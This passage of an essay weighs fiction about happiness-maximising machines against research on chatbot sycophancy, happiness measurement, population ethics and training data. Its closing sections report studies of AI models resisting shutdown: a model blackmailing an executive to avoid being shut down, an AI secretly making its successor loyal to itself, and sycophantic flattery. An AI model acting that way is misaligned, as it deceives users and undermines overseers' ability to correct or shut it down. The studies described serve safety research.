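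*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of social chatbots twice. Among those who continued, neither how intensely they used the chatbot nor their use of it for companionship had a significant direct link with later well-being. The best predictor by far was their well-being at the start. The paper argues for an indirect effect, in which AI companionship is associated with less human contact and so with lower well-being. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that flattery did not change how much time people spent with others. The two studies looked at different people and products, and neither shows that chatbots in general cause loneliness.

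### What developers say they want

Developers now say that they don't want this kind of success. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the update. Anthropic has much the same aim in asking Claude to be engaging only as a caring friend would be.

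In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training methods and standing instructions to steer the model away from flattery. In its longer account, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat personality and honesty problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users in trials like the new version. This last promise is the most important, because in April 2025 OpenAI gave more weight to favourable user trials than to its testers' doubts.

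It is harder to find out whether models comply. Cheng and colleagues' results show a wide gap between the stated aims and the models' behaviour, but the results come from GPT-4o and models of its generation, and developers have since released several newer ones. The best recent measurement comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who gave 14 models prepared messages and counted how often each agreed when it should have objected. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised that rate by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even one with a different user, while a long stretch of impersonal text slightly lowered it.

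This finding is awkward for developers, who use profiles and memory to make a chatbot more useful to each person. In 2025 OpenAI said it had no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. The 2026 experiment provides some evidence that it does, although the personas were synthetic and each model gave only one reply to each message.

Both measurements also cover only part of what the developers say they aim for. Agreeing with a false claim is usually bad for someone in the long run, but a chatbot could correct every error and still leave a person isolated or dependent. To check whether a model serves people's long-term interests, researchers have to follow its users for months or years and compare them with similar people who used something else. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues is a useful start.

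### How much of the premise survives

Stories about happiness machines combine a pressure to please with a single aim that overrides everything else. Today's chatbots are under that pressure, and the experiments show that it can lead them to lie and manipulate people, which no developer asked for. There is much less evidence that they have a single aim. In Williams and colleagues' therapy experiment, the same model encouraged a few users to harm themselves and gave good advice to the rest. This looks more like Turner's collection of habits than a plan to please everybody, though a cunning model with such a plan might behave in much the same way, since good advice also earned approval from the users who received it.

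The GPT-4o episode fits the sceptics' account better. The model became more flattering when OpenAI changed the balance among several reward signals, and less flattering when the company restored the earlier version. If ChatGPT had a terminal goal of pleasing people, it would have had a reason to resist the rollback, as the humanoids resist Sledge. It didn't resist, but that is only weak evidence against such a goal, because it probably had no way to resist.

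In this episode, the fairly single-minded pursuit of approval came from the process around the model. Engineers added a signal because it measured what users liked, the training favoured answers that raised it, and managers released the result because users in the trial had liked it. Commercial competition encourages this, since people prefer a flattering model and return to it. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces will correct the problem and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a release. A company can at least change course when users complain, which Prime Intellect could not do when Lawrence objected.

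The sceptics' case is about the way companies train chatbots now, so it doesn't rule out the fictional machine. A company could build a system that predicts how much users will approve of each possible plan and always chooses the plan with the highest prediction. Turner's argument would not cover that system, because it would be searching for approval directly.

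## Can a society's happiness be measured and made a target?

A chatbot has to please one user at a time, but making a whole society happy requires a measure that works for everybody and a way to combine the results when people's interests conflict. In "Isle of Happiness", by the Chinese science fiction writer Chen Qiufan, a prince tries this with a handful of guests. The story appears in *AI 2041* (2021), in which the computer scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee comments on each of Chen's ten stories.

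### An algorithm for happiness

Prince Mahdi, heir to the throne of Qatar, has designed an "algorithm for happiness" for Al Saeida, a luxurious artificial island. According to tianpan.co's summary of *AI 2041*, guests must share all their personal data to enter, including health records, social media, audio, and readings from cameras and wearable sensors. The AI uses the data to fit each guest's surroundings to their personality. Viktor Solokov, a once-famous Russian technology entrepreneur, gets a robot servant called Qareen. According to PUPUWEB's summary, his favourite music plays all the time, and the island meets his wishes before he expresses them.

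Viktor enjoys this at first but soon gets bored. The other guests, who include a film star, a poet and a neurobiologist, also find that the pleasure doesn't last, and they rebel. Mahdi's sister, Princess Akilah, privately thinks he has chosen the wrong goal. She wants a "eudaimonic" algorithm, named after the Greek word for flourishing, which would give people a community to take part in and a sense of purpose. She bases it on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which starts with food and shelter and rises through safety, belonging and esteem to fulfilling one's potential.

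Akilah is probably right, but Mahdi's algorithm also fails by its own standard. A machine that accurately tracked Viktor's pleasure would have noticed his boredom and tried something else, such as a difficult problem or a rival. Mahdi's AI seems to have tracked instead whether Viktor was getting what it predicted he would want. Akilah's algorithm would need a measure too, and a wristband can measure a pulse more easily than a sense of purpose.

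Lee thinks it is fairly easy to build an AI that raises profits or click rates, but much harder to build one that raises happiness. Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of AI 2041* reports that he expects sensors to read emotions in real time, but doubts that they will capture what drives a particular person. In his view, researchers would need a deeper understanding of neuroscience and psychology, new ways to predict lasting satisfaction, and a lot of trial and error. They would also need people's most private data. Goodreads lists federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stays on people's own devices, among the topics of his commentary. This might keep Viktor's secrets from Mahdi, but the algorithm could still use them to manage Viktor.

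Wolfe concluded in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews AI 2041* that Mahdi's project "only demonstrates the difficulty of quantifying notions like happiness". The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had mocked the same ambition fifty years earlier in "Experimenta Felicitologica" (1971), published in English as "In Hot Pursuit of Happiness". Its hero, the inventor Trurl, decides that he needs a unit of happiness before he can manufacture it. He defines one hed as the bliss of having a nail removed from your boot after walking four miles with it. He builds a machine that delights in whatever it looks at, but it doesn't impress his friend Klapaucius. He then builds a series of tiny societies, which he watches through a microscope, and they all go wrong.

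The hed is a joke, but it shares some faults with serious units of happiness. It measures relief, so a ruler could produce more heds by hurting people first and then relieving their pain. It also treats the pleasure of taking off a boot and the pleasure of hearing a song as different amounts of the same thing, which may not be true.

### How researchers measure happiness

Researchers mostly measure happiness by asking people about it. To measure life satisfaction, they often use the psychologist Hadley Cantril's question, which asks people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them, and say which step they are on. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by the average answer. To measure feelings as they happen, researchers signal people at random moments, usually by phone, and ask how they feel right then. Some researchers record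 bodily signals, such as heart rate, sweating, stress hormones and facial movements.

These methods can give different results even for a single medical procedure. In a 2003 experiment with 682 people having a colonoscopy, Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman had doctors leave the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end for half of the patients. This was uncomfortable but hurt less than what had come before. Despite the extra discomfort, these patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. A machine that minimised remembered pain would lengthen every colonoscopy, while one that minimised the sum of pain from moment to moment would never do so.

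Viktor tells the other guests that research shows people become less happy at high incomes. Three studies of Americans found no such decline. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that richer people placed themselves higher on the ladder, but that their everyday mood stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had asked people about their feelings at random moments, found that mood kept improving well beyond that income. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data together in 2023 and found that mood levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so. Researchers took 13 years to sort out this one correlation in one country.

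Countries also rank differently depending on the measure. Finland usually comes first on the ladder, but Latin American countries such as Paraguay have often led Gallup's ranking of how many people smiled, laughed or felt enjoyment the day before.

Sensors are an alternative to asking people how they feel, but they are better at detecting how aroused someone is than whether the feeling is pleasant. A racing heart could come from joy, terror or climbing stairs. Facial expressions are not much more reliable. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found in a 2019 review that people scowl only about 30 per cent of the time when they are angry, and often scowl for other reasons. So builders usually have to check a sensor's readings against what people say, which brings back the problems of asking.

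Of the three accounts of well-being in the first section, hedonism fits the momentary reports fairly well. The objective-list account fits none of these methods, since a man who never finds out that his friends are false could score highly on all of them.

### Dubai's happiness programme

Dubai has tried to govern partly by a measure of happiness. In 2014 it began installing screens at government service counters where people could press a happy, neutral or unhappy face. Two years later, the United Arab Emirates appointed a minister of state for happiness. Meanwhile, Smart Dubai, a government-backed body, was combining the city's services into a single app, DubaiNow. An executive told The Fortnightly Review that residents would eventually use it to pay bills and traffic fines, order a pizza, get a passport and start the washing machine remotely. Afterwards the app would ask them to rate their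 happiness by choosing from a row of emojis, from frowning to smiling. The robots in "Smile" also rely on emojis, but the people there don't choose their own.

Smart Dubai's theory of happiness covered more than its buttons could measure. *AI & Well-Being* (al-Azzawi, 2021) describes its "ABCDE" model, which divides people's needs into affective, basic, cognitive, deeper and enabling ones. But someone who presses a smiling face after paying a parking fine is mostly reporting that the payment went through, which gives almost no information about their deeper needs.

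Officials reported scores of around 90 per cent and aimed for 95 per cent by 2021. These scores come only from people who used a service and chose to respond, so they don't show whether the city became happier. The World Happiness Report, which the programme's managers didn't control, ranked the Emirates 28th in 2016 and 21st in 2025, but the average answer on the ladder rose only from about 6.6 to about 6.8. Those results cover the whole country, and much else happened in those years, including a pandemic. The programme may well have shortened queues, but no study seems to have compared Dubai's residents with similar people outside it, so its effect on their happiness is unknown.

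The city's thinking has since moved closer to Akilah's. Dubai Future Foundation's *Reinventing Happiness* (2025) imagines future governments building their policies around personal growth, relationships and shared purpose. The risks it lists include cultural clashes over what counts as fulfilment. These would be hard to avoid in a city whose residents come from all over the world.

### When the measure becomes the target

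Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed the problem in 1975 while studying British monetary policy. Governments hoped to control the economy through measures of the money supply that had moved predictably with it, but those relationships tended to break down when officials relied on them.

A case from Kingston University in London is closer to measuring happiness. Every year, final-year students at British universities answer a national survey about how satisfied they are with their courses, and newspapers use the answers in league tables. In 2008 someone recorded psychology lecturers at Kingston telling students to give high scores. One warned that if the university came bottom, nobody would want to employ its graduates. The body that funded universities removed the department's results from that year's survey.

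Before the league tables, a department had little to gain from a high score, so students' answers were a reasonable guide to its teaching. The tables gave everyone involved a reason to want a high score, including the students, whose degrees would lose value if they answered honestly. A department could try to raise its score with a ten-minute talk before the survey instead of spending years improving its teaching.

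Targets can still do good. From 2004, English hospitals were expected to treat, admit or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours. Staff responded partly by hurrying decisions, and a suspicious number of patients left just before the limit. But the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the policy reduced deaths among the affected patients by about 14 per cent. Hospitals had some ways to cheat, but much of what they did to meet the target helped patients.

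The balance depends on how easily those pursuing the target can find shortcuts. In "Dreaming of Plenitude", another story in *AI 2041*, Australians earn a currency called Moola by serving their communities. Hernandez's *The Digital Age of Enlightenment* describes how an AI scores people's empathy and compassion through a wristband and rewards high scorers with advantages such as a better place in job searches. People soon pursue status instead of kindness. They need only ordinary cunning to do this, whereas a superintelligence told to raise a city's average step on the ladder could choose when to ask, teach people to expect less, or persuade them that a 7 is a 9.

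### Adding people up

Even if someone solved all these problems and could measure each person's happiness exactly, a machine would still have to combine the measurements. Averages can hide inequality. The Dubai Future Foundation reports that more than 70 per cent of people in 30 countries called themselves happy in 2024, compared with 63 per cent in 2020, but that global inequality in happiness has grown by over 20 per cent in 12 years.

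A society of three people, with happiness levels of 8, 6 and 1, is enough to show the difficulty. The machine can lift the unhappiest person from 1 to 3 (option A), remove that person (option B), or leave the three as they are and add ten new people at 2 (option C).

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 17 | 14 | 35 | C |
| Highest average | 5.67 | 7 | 2.69 | B |
| Highest minimum | 3 | 6 | 1 | B |
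| Highest total for the original three, with death as zero | 17 | 14 | 15 | A |

Most people would choose A, but it comes first under only one of the four rules. Under the highest total, the best outcome is a large number of people with rather poor lives. Under the highest minimum, it is getting rid of the worst off, even though that rule sounds like the one most concerned with them. B need not involve killing anyone, and something like it can happen without any plan. Most residents of Dubai are foreigners whose right to stay usually depends on a job, so many who lose their work have to leave, and the city's average no longer includes their unhappiness.

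The fourth rule gives the answer most people want, because it counts only those who already exist and treats death as a loss. But suppose the machine then discovers a drug that puts all three people at 10. Their total would be 30, so under the fourth rule the machine would abandon A and drug everyone. Maximising the average or the minimum would also lead to the drug, while maximising the total would still lead to the crowd, by 35 to 30. A better way of combining the scores can't correct the fault in the measure itself, which gives 10 to someone in a stupor.

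### Eckersley's argument

It is natural to hope that a cleverer formula would avoid all the bad answers. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued in 2019 that none can. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, relies on proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Each proof takes a few principles that most people find obvious and shows that no complete ranking of outcomes can respect them all. One of the simplest uses four principles. Here it is with invented numbers, on a scale where any life above zero is worth living:

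1. Start with a thousand people at 90. Raise them all to 91 and add an enormous crowd of people at 1. The original thousand have gained, and the newcomers have lives worth living, so the new world is no worse than the first.
2. Now share everything equally, so that everyone is at 2. The thousand lose a great deal, but if the crowd is large enough, equality at 2 is at least as good as such an extreme division.
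3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is clearly better.
4. Compare the result with the thousand people at 90. A population with superb lives is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living, so going back to the start is no loss.

None of these steps makes things worse, and the third makes them better, but together they lead back to the starting world. That world would then have to be better than itself. A consistent ranking requires giving up at least one of the four principles.

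A machine that maximises the total gives up the fourth. Philosophers call the result the Repugnant Conclusion, and option C is a small version of it. A machine that maximises the average gives up the first, which has an even stranger consequence. If a million people are at 90, the machine would rather add one torture victim at −100 than another million people at 80, because the victim hardly changes the average while the million lower it to 85.

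Eckersley concludes that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives shouldn't have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. Letting it learn its objective from human choices wouldn't help, because any complete ranking would still break one of the principles. Officials face the same difficulty. Britain's health service, for example, compares treatments by the years of life they add, weighted by the quality of those years.

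A hospital manager may never have to choose between a thousand blissful people and an enormous drab crowd, but Eckersley argues that the same tensions already affect small decisions, such as how to divide doctors' time among treatments that affect how long people live, how well they live and whether they can have children. This is true, but the theorem shows only that every complete ranking gives an unwelcome answer somewhere, which is less than he needs, because that answer may be far from any case a hospital will face. Some philosophers also accept one of the unwelcome answers. Michael Huemer, for instance, has defended the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much about it. That is convincing for a very powerful machine, which might face the strange cases.

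### Remedies and what they cost

Eckersley proposes making the machine uncertain about its goal. In one version, it can rank one outcome above another, rank the two equally, or treat them as incomparable. It has to be uncertain about at least two steps of the circle above, because certainty about three would settle the fourth.

In the other version, the machine gives each comparison a probability. Any definite ranking must break at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities of breaking them add up to at least one. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> are those probabilities, then

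$$p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4 \ge 1, \quad \text{so the largest is at least } \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

However the machine divides its doubt among these obvious principles, it must assign at least one of them a 25 per cent or greater chance of being wrong. This minimum is lower for a longer circle of comparisons.

The machine still has to act. Suppose that, in the case of the three people, it gives a probability of 50 per cent to the rule that counts only the original three, which favours option A, 30 per cent to the highest total, which favours C, and 20 per cent to the highest average, which favours B. Eckersley suggests that the machine take the likeliest option only if it leads by some margin, and otherwise ask a person. If the margin is 25 points, A's lead of 20 is too small, so the machine asks, and the unhappiest person stays at 1 until somebody answers. Eckersley also suggests choosing at random,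 in proportion to the probabilities, among options whose chance of being best is above some threshold. Unless B falls below that threshold, the machine will remove the unhappiest person one time in five.

The drug is more worrying. It is the best option under rules with a combined probability of 70 per cent, and it leads C by 40 points, so the machine drugs everyone without asking. Although the machine is seriously uncertain about how to add happiness up, it is certain that the drug produces happiness. To be safe, it would have to be uncertain about that too.

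A machine that is uncertain about its goal can still maximise a single number, just as Allocator would with fixed weights for safety and flourishing. This happens if it weights each possible goal by its probability and adds up the results. Eckersley's remedy works only if the machine acts on its uncertainty in some other way, by asking or holding back.

He also conjectures that powerful machines with definite, open-ended goals will nearly always try to disempower others, while machines with uncertain goals won't unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. This is plausible, since people who are sure they know best have often been dangerous, but he doesn't prove it. A machine that was unsure which of five goals was right might still seek money and control, because they would help with all five.

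A second remedy is to pursue several objectives without combining them in a single total. Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index covers nine areas of life, including health, education, time use and culture. People count as happy if they have enough in areas that make up about two thirds of the total weight. A very high income can't make up for bad health and no free time, because anything above "enough" doesn't count. But somebody had to set the weights and decide how much is enough, and those decisions settle many of the trade-offs. Without any weights, a government could prefer one policy to another only if it was at least as good in every area, which is rare.

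Designers could also limit what the machine may do, whatever its goal. A rule against removing people would exclude B, and a rule requiring consent for drugs would stop the machine from imposing the drug. These limits are easier to state than a theory of happiness, and people can check whether the machine obeys them. But strict limits also exclude some good actions. If the machine may never make anyone worse off, it can't take a little from the person at 8 to help the person at 1. Looser limits would still let it arrange matters so that people agree, as Allocator did with Charlie.

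The last remedy is to let the public decide. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. Participants agreed about a great deal, and the organisers left out statements that divided them, including some about whether individual liberty or collective welfare should come first. That was reasonable for a chatbot, but a machine in charge of a society's happiness would face that question all the time. People who don't exist yet, such as the ten in option C, also can't vote.

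## What the stories have done to the public, researchers and AI models

People who vote on rules for an AI need some idea of what it might do, and many of them probably get that idea partly from films and novels. There is little evidence that decades of stories about machines like the humanoids have made the public more wary of AI or researchers more careful. The clearest evidence of an effect concerns AI models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text, including text about AI.

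### Hopes, fears and attitudes

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. They sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
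| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Gratification and alienation describe Béchard's novel almost exactly, though it came out six years later. Cave and Dihal also cite Asimov's *The Naked Sun* (1957), set on a planet where people live among robots and can hardly bear to be in the same room.

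In their account, control links each hope to its fear. This explains the fear of an uprising well, since people in an uprising lose control of their machines. It explains alienation less well, because a man with artificial companions might be able to change or switch them off whenever he liked, and he would still have no real company.

The survey shows which hopes and fears writers return to, but not what their readers came to believe. Researchers who study audiences have mostly asked people what they watch and what they think, then looked for a correlation. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, an early and preliminary study, people who had seen more films about robots had more positive attitudes towards robots. Three films in particular were associated with positive attitudes: *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*.

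*Wall-E* also shows people who have grown idle and helpless in the care of a spaceship's machines. If the film changed anyone's mind, it made people fonder of robots despite satirizing mechanical comfort, perhaps because they remember its lovable robot hero better than the passengers. But people who already like robots may watch more films about them.

In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used a survey to test whether watching science fiction, following the news and talking about technology influence attitudes to AI, separately and in combination. Asking about all three makes sense because people who watch a lot of science fiction may also read more technology news, but a survey can't rule out every other difference between keen viewers and everyone else. According to *The Social Impact of AI and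 Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research published up to 2025, the genre gives people a frame of reference for thinking about AI, but its effects on lay people are complex and depend heavily on context.

An experiment could test whether these stories change people's opinions about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), researchers measured people's opinions about AI before and after they read a packet of texts. One packet, labelled "Doomsday", contained articles about severe, large-scale risks. A similar experiment could give one group "With Folded Hands" instead of those articles, give a second group an unrelated story, and compare the groups' opinions a few months later. No published experiment seems to have done this with a story about a benevolent machine.

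The closest recent evidence is about other subjects. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers used AI to create personalised imagined futures that made distant policy risks feel close. The closer a risk felt, the more people's attitudes differed, and this link was stronger for satellites than for science funding (0.62 against 0.41 for each standard deviation of closeness). The researchers suggest that people had more settled opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years. Ideology also explained about six times as much of the variation in opinions about it.

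If they are right, stories about happiness machines might have a fairly large effect, since few people have a settled opinion about whether an AI should run the world for our benefit. But the explanation is based on a comparison of only two subjects, and novels aren't personalised.

### Writers and researchers

Some AI researchers say that fiction has influenced them. In the pilot study *What AI researchers read*, twenty researchers working in Britain described their leisure reading. The interviews suggested that literature plays a role in six areas, including choosing a career, choosing research topics and thinking about ethics. A sample of twenty volunteers can show that these kinds of influence exist, but not how common they are. The volunteers may also overestimate how much a favourite novel influenced them.

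Iceman publicly thanked members of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, for helping to edit *Friendship Is Optimal* before he posted it in November 2012. Many of them already took the dangers of AI seriously, so their help is better evidence of their influence on the story than of its influence on them. Iceman has since rejected much of the theory behind the story.

*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* also reached technical readers. Williams estimated that between 5,000 and 10,000 people had read it by April 2003. The next year, a reviewer in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, a magazine for computer security specialists, ranked it among the more important works of fiction about a technological singularity, the moment when machines smarter than people transform the world. Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and joined Anthropic in 2026, recommends it on his website. A blogger at Educating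 Silicon first heard of the novel from his list, according to the post *my ai reading list* (2025).

These records show that people who work on AI read the novel and thought well of it, but not that anyone built a system differently as a result. Evidence of that would be something like a design document that changed after its author read the novel, or a researcher's account of a decision the novel changed.

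The old mailing-list quarrel comes closer to showing an effect, because we can see how people used the fiction. Robin Lee Powell brought up Prime Intellect to explain an objection to Hibbard's plan. But Powell's argument about pleasure centres works without the novel, and Hibbard answered it without giving up the plan. The novel gave them a useful example that Powell could mention in one line, but it didn't settle their disagreement.

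Researchers have also influenced novelists. Béchard began with Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and asked what a kinder goal would do. Williams learned of the researchers' theory only after writing his book, but in a later essay he accepts its explanation of what went wrong. He calls his machine, Prime Intellect, under-engineered because it has no "supergoals", fixed purposes that rank above whatever people want at the moment, and he adds that Lawrence could have installed a better ethical system.

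### Stories in the training data

The text that chatbots learn from in the first stage of training includes stories like these. If the AIs in that text mostly behave badly, a chatbot may predict that an AI assistant will too. Because it answers by predicting what the assistant would say, it may then behave badly itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team filtered out text about AI, including villains such as HAL 9000, replacing about 9 per cent of the material. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a difficult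 decision. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The documents included research papers, news articles, science fiction passages and summaries of film plots.

The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the middle column but none like those in the right column.

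| Training text | Scenarios like the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that good examples help is strong, since they worked even on scenarios that had no matching documents. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The rate of misaligned choices rose from 45 to 51 per cent on one set of scenarios, which took the model from slightly better than chance to no better, and it did not rise on the other set. Filtering out text about AI helped on both sets, but the filter removed news and research along with fiction, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from removing the stories.

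Much of the effect survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from good examples chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Even the model that had learned from bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already seen many examples of it. They also report that other ways of adding the bad examples did cause lasting harm, so it remains unclear whether dark stories make bad models.

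The remedy is practical for companies to use. Adding the good examples only during the last tenth of the first stage of training gave most of the benefit, and average scores on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

### Anthropic's stories about good AI

Anthropic has tried a similar remedy on much larger models. In one of its tests, Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and in some runs it tried to blackmail him.

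Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Teaching Claude Why* and concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, with almost no examples of an AI using tools by itself. They think the model, faced with this unfamiliar situation, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from its original training text. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

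They wrote that the model "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. Headlines left out the qualification, including The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

The team then had a model write stories in which an AI acts in keeping with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations in which the AI stayed calm or set reasonable limits. Adding about 12,000 of them to documents explaining the constitution reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

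This is good evidence that stories about decent AIs improve a model's behaviour. It doesn't show that stories about wicked AIs caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without its absence having caused the problem. To test the cause, someone would have to train a model on the same text without the fiction and see whether the blackmail stopped.

Other kinds of text also reduced misconduct. When the team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which an assistant advises a user about an ethical dilemma, the model's misconduct fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. The conversations totalled only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), a tenth as many as the 12,000 stories contained. In separate work, Anthropic trained two open models with 32 billion parameters on documents explaining a set of rules, followed by examples of the rules in use. Misconduct fell from 68 to 5 per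 cent in one and from 54 to 7 per cent in the other. A good explanation of why some behaviour is right may therefore matter more than whether the explanation is a story. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of their stories made the difference.

Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied the techniques they describe, which include training on such documents and stories, to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. The LessWrong post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* welcomed this as the adoption of an idea that its author and others had promoted for years. Opus 4.5 did not resort to blackmail or similar misconduct in Anthropic's tests, but the company changed much else in its training at the same time, so this result can't be credited to the stories alone.

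None of these experiments tested a benevolent machine that goes wrong. Anthropic's scenarios involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Tice and colleagues included sycophancy, the weakness of Asimov's Herbie, in their scenarios, but their main scores combine it with deception and the pursuit of power. The blackmail test comes closest in one respect. Some models reasoned that they should act against the executive because being shut down would stop them from pursuing their goal of serving American interests. The humanoids defend their central brain for the same reason, but unlike the models, they act for the good of the people they overrule.

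This gap also matters for the remedy, because whoever generates stories about good AIs has to decide what good behaviour is. The humanoids' booklet of before-and-after pictures would also look like a set of stories about helpful machines. Anthropic's stories follow a constitution that covers what people want more carefully than the Prime Directive does, but a test for blackmail wouldn't show whether a model had become too protective.

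### What a plot can prove

Critics object that fiction about AI is usually about people. Williams calls his own novel "really a story about people," despite its godlike computer. Williamson traced the feeling in "With Folded Hands" to adults who had protected him too much as a child. If the humanoids represent overprotective parents, the story may show readers a lot about families but little about machines.

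Plots also need trouble, so writers have a reason to make a machine built for human happiness fail, whatever they think a real one would do. We therefore can't judge how often real machines would fail from how often fictional ones do.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. After hearing that a story ends in disaster, a reader should revise the odds that such machines are dangerous as follows:

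$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{disaster in the story} \mid \text{dangerous})}{P(\text{disaster in the story} \mid \text{safe})}.$$

Suppose writers would give nine in ten of these stories a disastrous ending whether the machines were dangerous or safe. The fraction is then 0.9 divided by 0.9, or one, so the odds don't change. Writers do care whether a plot is plausible, so the real fraction may be a little higher. But they also read one another, so fifty similar disasters are much weaker evidence than fifty independent opinions. *Fiction meets fact*, a study of a century of films about people and machines, argues that films can reveal what a society hopes for and fears, and where it may need rules, but can't predict how the technology will develop.

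This is a convincing case against counting stories, but a single story can still expose a gap in an instruction. If someone proposes that a machine should guard people from harm, Williamson's football example shows that the order leaves out people's enjoyment. The gap is there however rare such machines are in reality and whatever Williamson felt about his parents. Lawyers also use invented cases to find out what a draft law would permit.

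A reader still has to check that the disaster follows from the instruction and not from a plot convenience. The ban on football passes this check. Caroline's argument that everyone will eventually choose permanent pleasure fails it, because the argument rests on an assumption about human behaviour that nobody in the novel defends. The killings in "Smile" depend partly on the robots never having encountered grief, which better preparation could fix. Even a story that passes shows only that one wording is unsafe, not how likely anyone is to use that wording or whether a real system would follow it as rigidly as the humanoids do.

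According to *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), stories also let the public reason about feared scenarios, so that people can dismiss unfounded fears and reconsider those that had seemed too far-fetched to discuss. The same article warns that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI. This is a real danger, because a vivid story can make a risk feel close without adding any evidence that it is likely.

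Developers could use the stories more directly, as a source of test questions. For example, a test could have a healthy man of seventy ask his booking assistant to arrange a solo climb. The assistant could book the trip, warn him about the risks and then book it if he still wants to go, or lie that the route is closed. A model trained on thousands of stories about caring machines might do any of these, and a developer could find out which by giving it this request.
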